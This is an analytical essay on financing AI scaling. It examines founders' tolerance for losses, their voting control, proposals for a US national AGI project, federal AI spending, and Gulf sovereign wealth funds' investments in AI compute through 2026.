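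If they are right, the leader has a few months' head start on a technology that armies and companies need years to put to use. Their argument is much stronger for new weapons, which must be built and tested, than for software attacks, which don't require a factory or a retrained workforce. A state with nuclear weapons would also remain dangerous to a rival with better AI, unless the AI could reliably find and disable all its weapons.

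The evidence suggests that reaching AGI first is more likely to bring a valuable head start than a permanent victory. A head start would still justify spending more than commercial returns alone warrant, but funders would have to keep spending the extra money because each lead expires.

### What founders have said about losses

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave the clearest statement by the head of a large company in *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*, an interview published on September 18, 2025 (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025). He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that "the risk is higher on the other side". The greater danger, he said, was to plan for superintelligence in five years and see it become possible in three, as quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*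 (Smith, 2025).

Suppose building fast wastes $200 billion if superintelligence takes five years, and building slowly makes Meta late if it takes three. At a 20 percent chance of three years, building fast is worth it if being late would cost at least $800 billion. At 50 percent, the threshold falls to $200 billion. Zuckerberg's stated reason was the value the technology would create, so this is still a commercial bet, though a very large one.

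Mark Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026 suggests a different motive. He wrote that power will shift from individuals to large institutions if labs that build AI for companies and governments lead. Winning would then be worth something to him apart from the revenue. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) also quotes Matt Lane of the advocacy group Fight for the Future, who objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI that Meta designed.

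Sam Altman of OpenAI went further at Stanford University in spring 2024. He said he didn't care whether the company burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it was on the way to AGI and could pay its bills. The last condition matters because OpenAI relies on investors to pay those bills.

Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. But he also expects it to be profitable. At a conference in Riyadh that October, he said it would require $9 trillion of investment, which he called reasonable because profits could reach $4 trillion a year. Elon Musk has talked mainly about the cost of competing. In January 2024, when OpenAI was far ahead of his own company, he wrote that staying competitive in AI took at least several billion dollars a year.

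Amodei shares this belief but is more cautious about losses. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought compute in expectation of a trillion dollars of revenue and the revenue came in slightly lower or a year late. Brinsa recounts that in September Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Someone can therefore accept the first two steps of the argument and conclude that everyone should spend less.

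The most extreme remark is attributed to Google co-founder Larry Page. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in 2024 that Page had told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race. People often quote this as Page's own words, but it is hearsay from someone outside the company.

Apart from that remark, none of these men promised to keep spending with no hope of a return. They tolerate losses, but there is little sign that they are indifferent to price.

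### Does the talk mainly raise money?

A skeptic would point out that the idea of a decisive prize is an effective sales pitch, because an investor who believes that the winner takes everything will accept a high price and years of losses. In a 2023 pitch document obtained by the news site TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". By December 2026, Anthropic had the best publicly available model, and the best open-weight model was three months behind it. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund after publishing his essays, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion.

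However, some founders have said things that people who only wanted to raise money probably would not say. Altman said in 2025 that investors were "overexcited about AI", and Zuckerberg conceded that a collapse was possible, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg acknowledges possible AI bubble, defends Meta's aggressive investments* (2025). Amodei called for a slowdown weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares. Zuckerberg's interview is also hard to explain as a pitch, because Meta was then paying for its data centers from its own profits and his remark was more likely to worry shareholders than attract them.

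Whether founders sincerely believe that AGI is a decisive prize matters much more once investors stop believing them, because until that point the money arrives either way. Without that money, a founder who had used the idea only as a pitch would cut spending like anyone else, while one who believed it would look for other funding.

Investors have objected to Zuckerberg's spending before. Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022, partly because of his spending on virtual reality. He laid off about 21,000 people over the following months and cut capital expenditure in 2023, but he believed in virtual reality and kept funding it, even as the division's losses rose from $13.7 billion to $16.1 billion.

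### How belief turns into spending

A founder can act on a belief only with the authority to make the decision and the money to fund it. The table lists the most recent voting shares known with certainty, most of which date from before 2026.

| Company | Who has the deciding vote | Main money apart from AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61 percent of votes | Advertising |
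| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half | Advertising |
| SpaceX | Musk, with almost 80 percent before it merged with xAI | Satellite internet and rocket launches |
| Anthropic | A company the founders own, with 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote | Investors |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints the board | Investors |
| SoftBank | Son, the largest shareholder, with about a third | Loans and sales of other shares |

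Meta and Alphabet give their founders' shares ten votes each, so the founders can outvote everyone else while owning a small part of the company. Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta, and other shareholders can't replace him, though they can sell their shares.

Altman has no such protection. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The foundation that now appoints the board held about 26 percent of the shares after a reorganization in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft. Anthropic's founders are more secure, but their votes alone don't guarantee that they can run the company as they choose, because in 2023 it set up a trust with the power to elect most of its directors. In both companies, control is of little use without new money, because their compute commitments far exceed their own resources.

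Meta shows how much a founder with voting control and a profitable business can spend. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports third-quarter capital expenditure of $34.9 billion, or 54 percent of revenue, up from about 38 percent a year earlier. Free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Before that spending, the business therefore generated about $33 billion in cash in the latest quarter. At this rate, Meta could spend about $130 billion a year on data centers without borrowing or selling shares, as long as the advertising business held up and Zuckerberg wanted to.

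That is more than any founder could pay personally, and it doesn't depend on investors' opinion of AI. But it would cover only the current level of spending. If Meta doubled its capital expenditure to $280 billion, it would have to find about $150 billion a year elsewhere. It is already looking for more money, and Gerut reports that it will move funds to AI from virtual reality and create a new class of stock. If the new shares carry few votes or none, Zuckerberg could raise money from outsiders without giving up control. But those outsiders would have to want the shares, and the analyst Melissa Otto notes that investors keep asking how the spending will pay off.

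### Lenders and falling shares

SoftBank is mostly a collection of investments and has no advertising business, so Son pays for new investments by selling old ones or borrowing against them. In October 2025 SoftBank sold its whole stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion to help pay for its investment in OpenAI. It has also borrowed against its shares in the chip designer Arm. Its stated policy is to keep net debt below 25 percent of the value of its holdings in normal times, and below 35 percent in an emergency.

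Suppose such a company has holdings of $200 billion and debt of $40 billion, or 20 percent of the holdings' value. It can borrow and invest another $13 billion before reaching the 25 percent limit. If its holdings instead lose 40 percent of their value, the same debt is a third of what remains. Even if Son's belief in AGI hasn't changed, the company can't borrow for AI under its normal policy and may have to sell shares when prices are low.

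Founders' own fortunes have the same weakness, because they are mostly shares in the companies that are spending the money. Selling those shares also pushes their price down. Musk sold about $23 billion of Tesla shares in 2022, the year he bought Twitter, and Tesla's share price fell by about two thirds, partly because of his sales.

How long a founder could fund AI scaling alone depends on how much cash he could raise by selling shares. Zuckerberg and Page were each worth around $200 billion at times in 2025, and Musk passed $500 billion that October. If AI shares had fallen by half when private investors left, and taxes and the discount on selling so many shares took 40 percent of the rest, a $200 billion fortune would yield roughly $60 billion in cash and a $500 billion fortune roughly $150 billion.

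| What the founder pays for | First-year cost | Years from $60 billion, if costs stay flat / double yearly | Years from $150 billion, if costs stay flat / double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research program with one frontier model a year | $8 billion | 7.5 / 3.1 | 19 / 4.2 |
| Compute on the scale of OpenAI in 2026 | $50 billion | 1.2 / 1.1 | 3 / 2 |
| Capital expenditure on the scale of Meta in 2026 | $140 billion | 0.4 / 0.4 | 1.1 / 1 |

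Revenue would make the money last longer, as would cheaper chips after a crash. A founder could keep one laboratory near the frontier for a few years. But if costs double every year, a fortune two and a half times as large would fund only about one more year, and no founder could pay for the worldwide build-out, at roughly $1 trillion a year, for more than about two months.

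## Proposals for national AI projects and what governments spend directly

A national AI project is a program in which a government directs and largely pays for the training of frontier models. Governments can raise more money through taxes and borrowing than any founder can. Since 2024, several American authors have proposed that the US government use this capacity to build AGI, or predicted that it will. The US government already spends billions of dollars a year on AI, but very little of that goes to training frontier models.

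### The main American proposals

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The details describe a purchasing program, not the secret government laboratory the name suggests. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data center companies. The companies would presumably still own their models and data centers. The Commission did not name a sum.

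It also proposed that the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for US defense orders, which suppliers must fill before any others. A government project could then get scarce chips without outbidding Microsoft or Amazon. But most of those chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers, so the world's total compute would hardly grow.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *IV. The Project* mainly forecasts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, though he also argues that nothing else would work. He expects the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The labs and cloud companies would form a joint venture with the government, or work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, but he doesn't expect the government to take them over outright.

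The most detailed funding plan is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Their main worry is theft. They believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, in which case faster American progress helps China too.

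They would put the Energy Department in charge, because it has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear nonproliferation. But most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a project day to day. The department would therefore supervise a partnership with the labs and closely monitor security and the chain of command.

Harris and Harris consider it hard for the government to pay for everything. The big cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending (the part of the budget that Congress votes on each year). The $740 billion that the four largest companies plan for 2026 would be roughly 40 percent. So private investors would keep paying for more capable models. In return, they would get the profits from any model that the project could sell securely,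 and perhaps tax relief. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI, which investors neglect.

| | The Commission | Aschenbrenner | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money would buy | Contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies | Chips, power and a merged research team | Government money: security, control and oversight. Private money: more capable models |
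| Who would own the project | Probably the companies | A joint venture, or contractors | A public-private partnership under the Energy Department |
| Who would pay | Congress | Congress, with trillions | Mostly investors |

Only Aschenbrenner's version would clearly replace investors who had given up on scaling. The Commission's could too, if Congress made the contracts large enough. The plan by Harris and Harris would make a profitable build-out safer from spies but do little to extend an unprofitable one, because it depends on investors who still expect a profit. In the earlier example of a $50 billion run that brings in $20 billion, a share of the revenue would not persuade anyone to invest, and somebody would still have to provide the other $30 billion.

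### Why a national project is not inevitable

Aschenbrenner writes that a government AI project is inevitable and that the only open questions are when it will start and how well it will be run. One objection is that governments have let private industry develop most technologies that armies depend on. Tank factories need electricity and steel, for example, but no government ran a project like the Manhattan Project to develop either. Armed forces buy these goods on the open market and keep only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls nearly the whole chain, from the material to the finished bomb.

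Whether the government needs to guard AGI itself depends on how much else an army needs to use it as a weapon. If a model needs secret data, special tools and trained staff before it is useful to an army, the government can protect those and leave the model to the market. But if the model can break into a rival's networks on its own, anyone who copies its weights can use it as a weapon. I think cyber operations fit the second case better than most military uses do, which gives the government a strong reason to guard the best models.

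Guarding a model costs much less than training one. A government can make security a condition of its contracts, vet the staff, restrict exports or demand a say in important decisions, while investors pay for the chips. Aschenbrenner may therefore be right that national security agencies will become closely involved but wrong that the government will spend trillions. Only funding bears on whether scaling continues after investors leave, though people who discuss his forecast often treat control and funding as one question.

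A national project might also start too late. If officials recognize the danger only once AGI exists, followers could already be close behind, and an expensive project would secure only a short lead. A government could avoid this by taking control of most large data centers early, but it would have to act before there was much evidence to justify the takeover.

### What Washington spends on AI

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body Congress had set up, urged the government to double its non-defense spending on AI research every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. According to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the actual figure for fiscal 2025 was about $3.3 billion, roughly a fifth of that year's target.

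The $32 billion was for research in general, so even the full amount would not have been a national AI project. CSIS argues that public and private research complement each other. Federal agencies paid for early work that had no market, including the first AI program in the 1950s and the first chatbot in the 1960s, and companies later built products on such work. CSIS therefore wants the government to fund subjects like cybersecurity and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), where no single company can capture the benefit. It would leave the largest training runs to industry, and private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

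The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time they had a separate line. About $9.4 billion of this was for flying drones, with further sums for ships, submarines and ground vehicles. Software meant to make them work together accounted for $1.2 billion. Drones run small models that fit on their own chips, so this budget could grow several times over without any of it going to training a frontier model.

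In mid-2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of about $800 million is roughly the estimated cost of one final training run on the scale of Grok 4. Each company's share is too small to matter much. At the rate Anthropic was paying for compute in the third quarter of 2026, $200 million would have lasted less than two days.

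AI spending by the intelligence agencies is harder to judge because the government doesn't publish what share of their budget goes to AI. Civilian and military intelligence together received about $106 billion in fiscal 2024. A $1 billion training run would take less than 1 percent of that, so an agency could pay for one without the public knowing. A $30 billion cluster would take more than a quarter and would be very hard to hide from the power company and the chip suppliers.

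President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and officials compare it to the Manhattan Project more often than any other program. The Energy Department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train models on the data, and build AI agents that can plan and run experiments. The order provided no money and made the work depend on funding from Congress. Earlier in 2025, Congress had approved $150 million to prepare the laboratories' data and build scientific models with industry, and in December the department announced about $320 million of investments.

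The department's planned computers are more impressive than these sums. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. At 35 percent utilization, that many chips could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about ten weeks. The department can plan on this scale because Nvidia and Oracle are partners and industry is to supply part of the investment. Scientists working on materials, fusion and medicine are also to share Solstice, and they would have to give it up during such a run.

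| Program | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Federal non-defense AI research, fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion | Early-stage research |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Drones and other vehicles |
| Pentagon contracts with four labs, 2025 | Up to $0.8 billion | Adapting and using existing models |
| Genesis Mission investments, December 2025 | $0.3 billion | AI for science |

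These figures cover different years and mix requests with money spent, so adding them up would be misleading. Even so, their total would be less than 3 percent of what the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026, and hardly any of the government money is for frontier training.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 Trump proposed an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, but gave few details about its mission or authority (Graham 2026, *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?*). The comparison raised the possibility of very large spending, because the Space Force, a military branch that Congress created in 2019, receives tens of billions of dollars a year.

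On October 4, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States in the lead, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton heads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. A few days earlier, Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), so the task force's name doesn't mean that it will build superintelligence.

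The group adopted a charter at its first meeting, on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also set up protocols, several committees and a study of risks (Reuters, 2026, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). It has told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is less clear how the group would punish a lab, since the accord that AI executives signed at the White House shortly before was voluntary.

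The announcement gave the Force no budget, and a president can't create one without Congress. Its members could still influence how money that Congress has already voted is spent. Michael, for instance, has a say in what the Pentagon's technology offices buy. The main product the Force has planned so far is a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due after 120 days according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), or in February 2027. The Force shows that the White House takes AI seriously as a matter of national security, but it doesn't fund AI scaling.

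### Military customers mostly buy the use of existing models

An air force usually pays the manufacturer to design a new fighter, years before the first one flies. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin implies this kind of contract. Currently, though, AI developers train general models for all their customers, and militaries pay to adapt them and run them on their own data. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, gives intelligence analysis, command and control, and targeting as examples.

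Military purchases of AI use are ordinary revenue to the developer, which spends part of the money on the chips needed to provide the service. If half is left over, a military that buys $1 billion of AI use a year contributes $500 million toward the next training run. To close a $30 billion gap, it would have to buy $60 billion of use, more than four times the Pentagon's entire budget request for autonomous systems.

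A military could pay for training more directly by promising to buy a model that doesn't exist yet. In 2020, the US government similarly ordered hundreds of millions of COVID-19 vaccine doses before regulators had approved any vaccine. If the Pentagon promised $30 billion for the first model to pass a set of secret tests, a developer could borrow against the promise and start training. The Pentagon would also have to decide in advance what it wanted and how much that was worth, which the 2025 contracts don't require.

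Political disputes can also put military revenue at risk. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over Anthropic's limits on the use of its models, and Bego treats the dispute as a warning to companies that come to depend on such customers.

Bego also explains how defense spending on AI could grow while money for frontier models shrinks. If investors lose faith in the returns, attention could move from the most capable models to cheaper ones that anyone can download, and from building AI to using it. Much military AI has little need for giant data centers, so a defense ministry could make the same shift without losing much. Private investment in defense companies exceeded $48 billion in 2025, much of it for AI and drones, and Bego reports that fear of an AI bubble has already led some investors to switch to defense technology.

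The best open-weight model is Chinese and about three months behind the frontier. A Western military that refused to use it would have to accept a lag of about six months, which would matter little for logistics, translation or sorting satellite images. A few months can matter to intelligence and cyber agencies, so any strategic premium for frontier models probably comes mostly from them.

In the same paper, Bego argues that rivalry between states could keep frontier spending high for longer, because governments may come to see the leading companies as too important to fail and take over some of their infrastructure costs. Bego doesn't predict that spending will collapse, but judges the military market too small to offset the industry's capital spending. Bego also deliberately leaves AGI out, so the paper doesn't cover governments that believe in the decisive prize. I find the argument convincing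 for governments that don't believe in it, because they have little reason to pay for the frontier when a slightly older model will do.

### What would turn a proposal into an appropriation

A president can announce a project, but only Congress can fund it, and it normally does so one year at a time. Congress often misses the deadline and passes a continuing resolution, which keeps spending near the previous year's level and generally prevents new programs from starting. Harris and Harris therefore want "no-year" funding, which an agency can keep until it is spent. Congress rarely grants this because doing so reduces its control over the agency.

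The Pentagon has some room to act without a new law. Congress has recently let it move about $6 billion a year between accounts for urgent and unforeseen needs. That could pay for a frontier training run on rented chips, if the congressional committees didn't object, but not for a $30 billion cluster.

A crisis is the most likely reason for Congress to go further. Aschenbrenner's model is March 2020, when Congress went from nearly ignoring COVID-19 to appropriating more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks. He expects a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems or helping novices make biological weapons, to have the same effect. He also thinks proof of Chinese spying in the labs could be a major part of the trigger.

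I think the pandemic is a poor guide to an AI project, although it shows that Congress can move fast. Most of the 2020 money went to households and businesses all over the country that had already lost income. A national AI project would pay a few companies for chips and power, to prevent a harm that had mostly not happened yet. An AI disaster could also persuade Congress to restrict training instead of paying for more of it.

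Harris and Harris also doubt that Congress would appropriate enough money without warnings that AI was obviously like a weapon of mass destruction, and by then it would probably be too late to build a secure project. The original Manhattan Project was slow to start even with such a warning. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

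By early December 2026, no AI incident had produced a response on this scale. The government had responded to faster progress and growing alarm with the voluntary accord and the task force.

The release of R1 by China's DeepSeek in January 2025 was arguably a rival's breakthrough. The model was only modestly behind the best American ones and much cheaper to train, and AI shares briefly fell. But R1 was a poor argument for a huge appropriation, since it suggested that a follower could get close without spending much. A Chinese model that was clearly ahead, and that had needed far more compute than any American company could afford, would make a much better case. No such model had appeared by December 2026.

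Congress has not voted for a national AGI project either. It took a much smaller step in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The Force could recommend more in its February 2027 report, around when presidents usually send Congress their next budget request. Without an emergency bill, money from that request would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest, still in time for Aschenbrenner's forecast.

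## Gulf sovereign wealth as a source of money for AI compute

The largest sovereign wealth funds of Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) hold about $5 trillion, according to Semafor. The ruling families choose the people who run these funds, so a Gulf ruler who wants to fund AI doesn't have to persuade a legislature. Between them, the funds have bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and they are paying for data centers in the Gulf, the United States and Europe.

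Most of the money begins as oil and gas revenue. State oil companies pay taxes, royalties and dividends to the government, which spends them on salaries, subsidies and defense. In good years the government passes some of what is left to its funds. The Middle East Institute describes the "massive capital injections" that followed the post-pandemic rise in oil prices. In bad years a fund has to rely on its investment income, sell some of its investments, or borrow.

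Saudi Arabia runs a budget deficit at higher oil prices than the UAE does. The IMF estimated in 2025 that Saudi Arabia needed an oil price of a little over $90 a barrel to balance its budget, while the UAE needed about $50.

The table shows the funds that matter most for AI, with L'imad for comparison. The figures for the Abu Dhabi funds come from AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026) and The National (2026). All amounts are rough because some funds publish very little.

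| Fund | Assets | Main connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | $1.1 trillion | A broad portfolio of foreign investments |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | about $1 trillion | A data center partnership with MGX, BlackRock and Microsoft |
| Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia | $910 billion | Humain, a Saudi AI company |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | over $500 billion | Stakes in Anthropic and xAI |
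| Mubadala, Abu Dhabi | $385 billion | Co-founder of MGX |
| L'imad, Abu Dhabi | $300 billion | Little, since it mostly owns ports, railways and other local companies |

### From the funds to the chips

The simplest way for a Gulf fund to finance compute is to buy new shares in an AI lab, which then spends much of the money on compute. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to use its $65 billion funding round in May to expand computing capacity. MGX took part in that round, and so did Qatar's fund, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

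Funds also buy existing data centers, which adds no compute. MGX and its partners recently finished buying Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, at a valuation of about $40 billion. Only the further $5 billion they committed to expansion will pay for new capacity.

New construction can be too expensive for even a large fund to finance alone. Mistral, an AI company, the French state bank Bpifrance and MGX plan to build up to 3 gigawatts of data centers in France. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the full 3 gigawatts would cost about $114 billion, so lenders or customers would have to supply most of the money.

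### MGX

Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, founded MGX in 2024. MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (Dina, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, MGX joined four funding rounds for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that raised $237 billion in total, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026).

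MGX probably supplied a small part of that sum. It planned to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to Bu (2026) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, citing Bloomberg. Ten billion dollars is about 4 percent of $237 billion.

On July 1, 2026, MGX closed its first fund at $49 billion, $4 billion above its target, according to Quartz (2026). The money came from Gulf sovereign funds, and from pension funds and other large institutions in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Dina therefore compares MGX to a global asset manager. The manager of such a fund normally has a duty to seek returns for its investors and must pay them back after a fixed term, often about ten years. Investors usually can't withdraw early, so MGX could keep investing through a slump. However, investors could refuse to join its next fund.

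MGX also talks about price as a commercial investor would. In a statement that Reddy quotes, it promised "disciplined investments". A spokesperson told Bloomberg that buying Anthropic shares over several rounds had kept MGX's average entry price attractive (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). On the day Anthropic listed, MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on its stake.

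MGX's shares in three competing labs are weaker evidence of its motives. An ordinary investor would spread its money this way to reduce risk, and a government that wanted good relations with whichever lab won would do the same.

So far, MGX's money has probably added little compute that other investors would not have paid for. Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer in Anthropic's listing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Gulf News. If MGX had not bought its shares, another investor would have.

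### Stargate UAE, Humain and the American chip licenses

Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, on a campus that could grow to 5 gigawatts. G42 is developing it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In June, Hancock reported that the first 200 megawatts should start operating before the end of 2026 and that the whole campus would cost around $30 billion. That figure is plausible for the first gigawatt but seems too low for all 5. At Epoch AI's rate, 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion.

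Equipping these data centers takes US approval as well as money. Since 2023 the United States has required a license to export advanced AI chips to the Gulf states. In May 2025 it agreed on an AI partnership with the UAE, which promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. That November, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, under security and reporting conditions. The campus received its first Nvidia chips in May 2026.

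At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, or a third of Stargate UAE's first phase. A gigawatt could power about 500,000. A training run of Grok 4's size would take almost seven months on 35,000 chips at 35 percent utilization. G42 and Humain would need much larger licenses to compete with the leading labs from their own data centers.

The licenses give Abu Dhabi a reason to accept a lower return than other investors. If an investment in an American data center also helps the UAE get chips, it is worth more to Abu Dhabi than to a pension fund that would earn the same profit. The UAE has made other concessions for American technology. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove equipment made by China's Huawei.

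The US government benefits too. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, whom Hancock quotes, calls the Gulf "an external accelerator" for American AI. But if private investors left and Gulf governments wanted to build more at home, the US government could still refuse the licenses. The Gulf governments could then spend the money on data centers in the United States, where they would have less control over the compute.

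Saudi Arabia's Humain needs the same licenses and is also short of money. Its announced goal of about 6 gigawatts by 2034 would cost almost $230 billion at Epoch AI's rate. In early 2026 it invested $3 billion in xAI and later received SpaceX shares in exchange. On November 1 PIF sold 49 percent of Humain to the state oil company Aramco, which is to put $2.6 billion into Humain this year, according to *Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 faces a costly war test* (Hancock, 2026). At the same rate, $2.6 billion would pay for about 70 megawatts without loans or partners.

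The sale moved part of Humain from one state-owned company to another. Tim Callen, a former head of the IMF's mission to Saudi Arabia, told Hancock that he expects more such deals. These deals can keep an AI company going without private investors, but Aramco's spending still has a cost for the Saudi state, which depends on the company's taxes and dividends.

### How far the money would go

Global SWF, a consultancy that tracks sovereign funds, forecasts that Gulf funds will invest $136 billion in 2026, their second-busiest year on record (Martin, 2026, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*). That total covers every sector, including ports, banks and property. If all of it went into AI data centers, it would equal about 18 percent of what the four largest American technology companies plan to spend in 2026, or 14 percent of worldwide spending on the build-out. MGX's $49 billion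 fund would cover less than three weeks of that worldwide spending.

Gulf funds can finance more construction by borrowing. The data center partnership of MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and Kuwait's fund aims to raise $30 billion from investors and borrow the rest to fund as much as $100 billion of projects. At that ratio, $136 billion could support about $450 billion of construction. However, lenders would be among the first to stop funding data centers that no longer earned enough to repay their loans, so Gulf funds couldn't count on borrowing as much after an AI crash.

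The funds could also sell other investments. The three Abu Dhabi funds in the table own about $1.8 trillion. If they earned 6 percent a year, they could spend a little over $100 billion a year on AI without shrinking, as long as they made no other new investments and the government took none of the income. Even then, they would pay for only about a tenth of the worldwide build-out.

Keeping one lab near the frontier would be far easier to fund. A research program costing about $8 billion a year would use less than half a percent of the three funds' assets annually. Abu Dhabi could sustain that spending for decades, but not if the cost doubled every year.

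### What the Iran war changed

The war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, cut off much of the income that goes into the funds. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for most of the Gulf's oil and gas. Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas fell from around 20 million tons a quarter to less than 2 million, according to Fortune (2026). Harici cites a World Bank forecast that the economies of Qatar and Kuwait will shrink by more than 5 percent this year.

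Gulf funds invested a record $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, almost half of it in the United States, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). The five biggest Gulf spenders invested almost $26 billion from March to May, a faster rate than in the previous five years, as Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026) reports. DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) had predicted in March that the Iran war would reduce Gulf investment abroad. Qatar's fund bought more of Anthropic in the same quarter that the country's gas exports collapsed.

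The main reason is that the funds invest only a small fraction of their assets each year. The $26 billion was about half a percent of their $5 trillion, and their foreign investments kept paying dividends while tankers were stuck in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can also export some oil by routes that avoid the strait. Large deals take months to negotiate, so the funds probably decided on some of the spring's investments before the war. There were also bargains, and Wael Younan of the asset manager TCW told Semafor that the funds had the cash to buy what others had to sell.

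The war may still have had a cost. Global SWF wrote in June that there was no sign of a slowdown "(yet)" (Fortune, 2026). A Gulf official told Mills, Uppal and Maccioni of Reuters that governments would look at their balance sheets after the war and then work out how to cover the losses. *Iran War Threatens the Economies of Trump's Gulf Allies* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a June peace deal did not last and that the United States and Iran were striking each other again by the end of August.

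Saudi Arabia is under the most visible pressure. In November the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, struck PIF's headquarters twice in less than a week. Callen reports in AGSI's *The 2027 Saudi Budget* (2026) that the government expects the economy to shrink by 2.1 percent in 2026 and the deficit to reach $65 billion, about $20 billion more than planned. The deficit exceeded the plan because the government spent more on stockpiling goods and on subsidies, even though revenue was 3.8 percent above budget. The government borrowed to cover the gap and plans to cut spending by 3 percent in 2027.

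PIF is borrowing too. It sold $7 billion of bonds in May, took out a $3 billion loan in the autumn, and is considering raising money against the future revenue of companies it owns. Callen told Hancock that PIF will have to choose projects that still make sense at higher interest rates. Debt makes a fund more sensitive to price because it has to compare the return on the borrowed money with the interest.

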